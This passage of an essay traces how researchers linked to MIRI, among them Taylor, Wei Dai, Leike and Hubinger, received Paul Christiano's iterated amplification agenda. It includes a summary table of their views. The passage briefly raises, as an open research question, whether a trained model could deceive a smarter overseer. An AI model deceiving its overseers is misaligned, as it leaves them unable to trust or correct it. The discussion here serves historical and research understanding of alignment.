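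Christiano also argued that his problem was strictly easier than MIRI's. Both programmes have to break thinking into small steps, but MIRI's steps must be simple enough for a computer chip to carry out, while his only have to be simple enough for a person. Anyone who could write down MIRI's steps could therefore give them to people. Wei Dai wasn't convinced, because the first step of MIRI's solution might be to search for whatever best serves one's utility function, and people don't have utility functions.

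### Leike and Hubinger

Jan Leike, one of the DeepMind researchers behind recursive reward modelling, is MIRI-adjacent only in the loosest sense: he discussed these ideas on LessWrong. Asked about Christiano's agenda in 2018, he began his answer with "I'm not entirely sure" and added that other people seemed to struggle with it too. His team had understood amplification to be something quite different while developing their own method. By the time of this answer, he listed debate, recursive reward modelling and AlphaGo as examples of amplification, and couldn't see what *wouldn't* count.

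Christiano explained that iterated amplification was a general framework that covered any way of doing the amplification and the distillation. He liked it because each step looked easier than the whole problem, although he expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty. Leike seems to have been unsure what Christiano was proposing, but he called him "a very brilliant researcher" and looked forward to his future work.

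Evan Hubinger's work is the strongest evidence that Christiano's ideas gained acceptance inside MIRI. Hubinger was a research fellow there when he published *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* in May 2020, and MIRI paid for the work. Five of the 11 proposals have "amplification" in their names. Hubinger left out any approach that starts from new foundations instead of current machine learning, so MIRI was supporting research on the kind of AI that some of its staff had thought nobody could align.

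Hubinger wrote the basic loop compactly. If M is a model, Amp(M) is a person who answers questions with M's help, and training repeatedly changes M to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data, computing power and time, this would settle on a model for which

M = Amp(M),

which is HCH. Hubinger then asked four questions of each proposal. Would we like a model that really pursued the training objective? Will training produce such a model? Can developers afford the training? And will the finished system be able to do what people want from advanced AI?

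The answers for amplification depend on questions Christiano's readers had been arguing about for years, such as whether a model could deceive a smarter overseer and whether a tree of people can match sudden insight. Hubinger hoped developers could keep this tree, called HCH, safe by choosing who is in it and what they do, but those people could still follow a bad policy by accident.

Hubinger was clearly working on amplification's problems but didn't claim it would succeed. The overview also doesn't explain why the idea deserved so much attention. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

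| Reader | Connection to MIRI | How far persuaded | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor | Led its 2016 machine-learning agenda | Planned research based on the ideas | They address the whole problem |
| Wei Dai | Technical discussion on LessWrong | Thought them worth attention | None |
| Dewey | Assessed it for a funder | Thought something similar would probably work | People can approve each step of reasoning |
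| Leike | Discussion on LessWrong | Interested, but unsure what they were | Christiano's ability |
| Hubinger | Research fellow | Worked on their problems | None |

None of the five readers gave Christiano's habits of stating objections, giving probabilities or writing short posts as a reason. Nor did the reader who came to work on the agenda after reading Zhu's FAQ, or the one who nominated "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" for LessWrong's review because of someone else's comment. There is better evidence that Christiano's concreteness was a reason than that any of these three habits was. Taylor valued having a strategy to examine, and even Wei Dai accepted that a concrete proposal is easier to criticise.

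### Conversations, reputation and AlphaGo

The few people who published their views may not be typical of everyone who read the essays. When Taylor's July post appeared, Wei Dai had been thinking of complaining publicly about knowing at least four people with unpublished objections to Christiano's approach. "Now that's down to three," Wei Dai wrote. People who agreed with Christiano may have kept just as quiet, but the unpublished views we know about were critical.

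A reader who finds an author unusually candid may also trust the argument more and later remember only the argument, so the habits might have helped without any reader saying so. Private conversation makes this harder to judge. Taylor and Fallenstein both credited long discussions, and someone who has heard Christiano answer objections in person may not need to see them in print.

Christiano's reputation probably mattered too. Dewey thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view a chance as low as 1%, because thoughtful researchers there believed in their programme. Other readers could reasonably have trusted Christiano in the same way, since he had worked with MIRI's researchers before most of the essays appeared. They would then have taken his proposals seriously in almost any style.

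Meanwhile, AI was advancing. The MIRI newsletter that mentioned Taylor's post also reported that AlphaGo had won 60 games in a row against top professionals and that AI had beaten leading poker players. Taylor counted the success of deep learning as evidence that AI systems do better when they learn how to reason than when people write the rules. By 2020, when Hubinger's overview appeared, anyone following the field had far more reason to study learned systems than in 2014, whether or not they had read Christiano. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, a tenth-anniversary look back at the essay of that name, wrote that its approach had become more or less the standard way of thinking "even if people forgot the original arguments". This progress hasn't persuaded everyone. In an August 2026 debate that gustaf (2026) wrote up in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky still thought that existing institutions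 could not align superhuman AI.

In the exchange with Leike, Christiano said that DeepMind had apparently arrived at recursive reward modelling mostly on its own, and that other researchers had published two methods of the same general form at about the same time as his work. He didn't treat the spread of amplification as proof of his influence, and thought people would quite likely end up training AI in this way "even if people never read anything I write".
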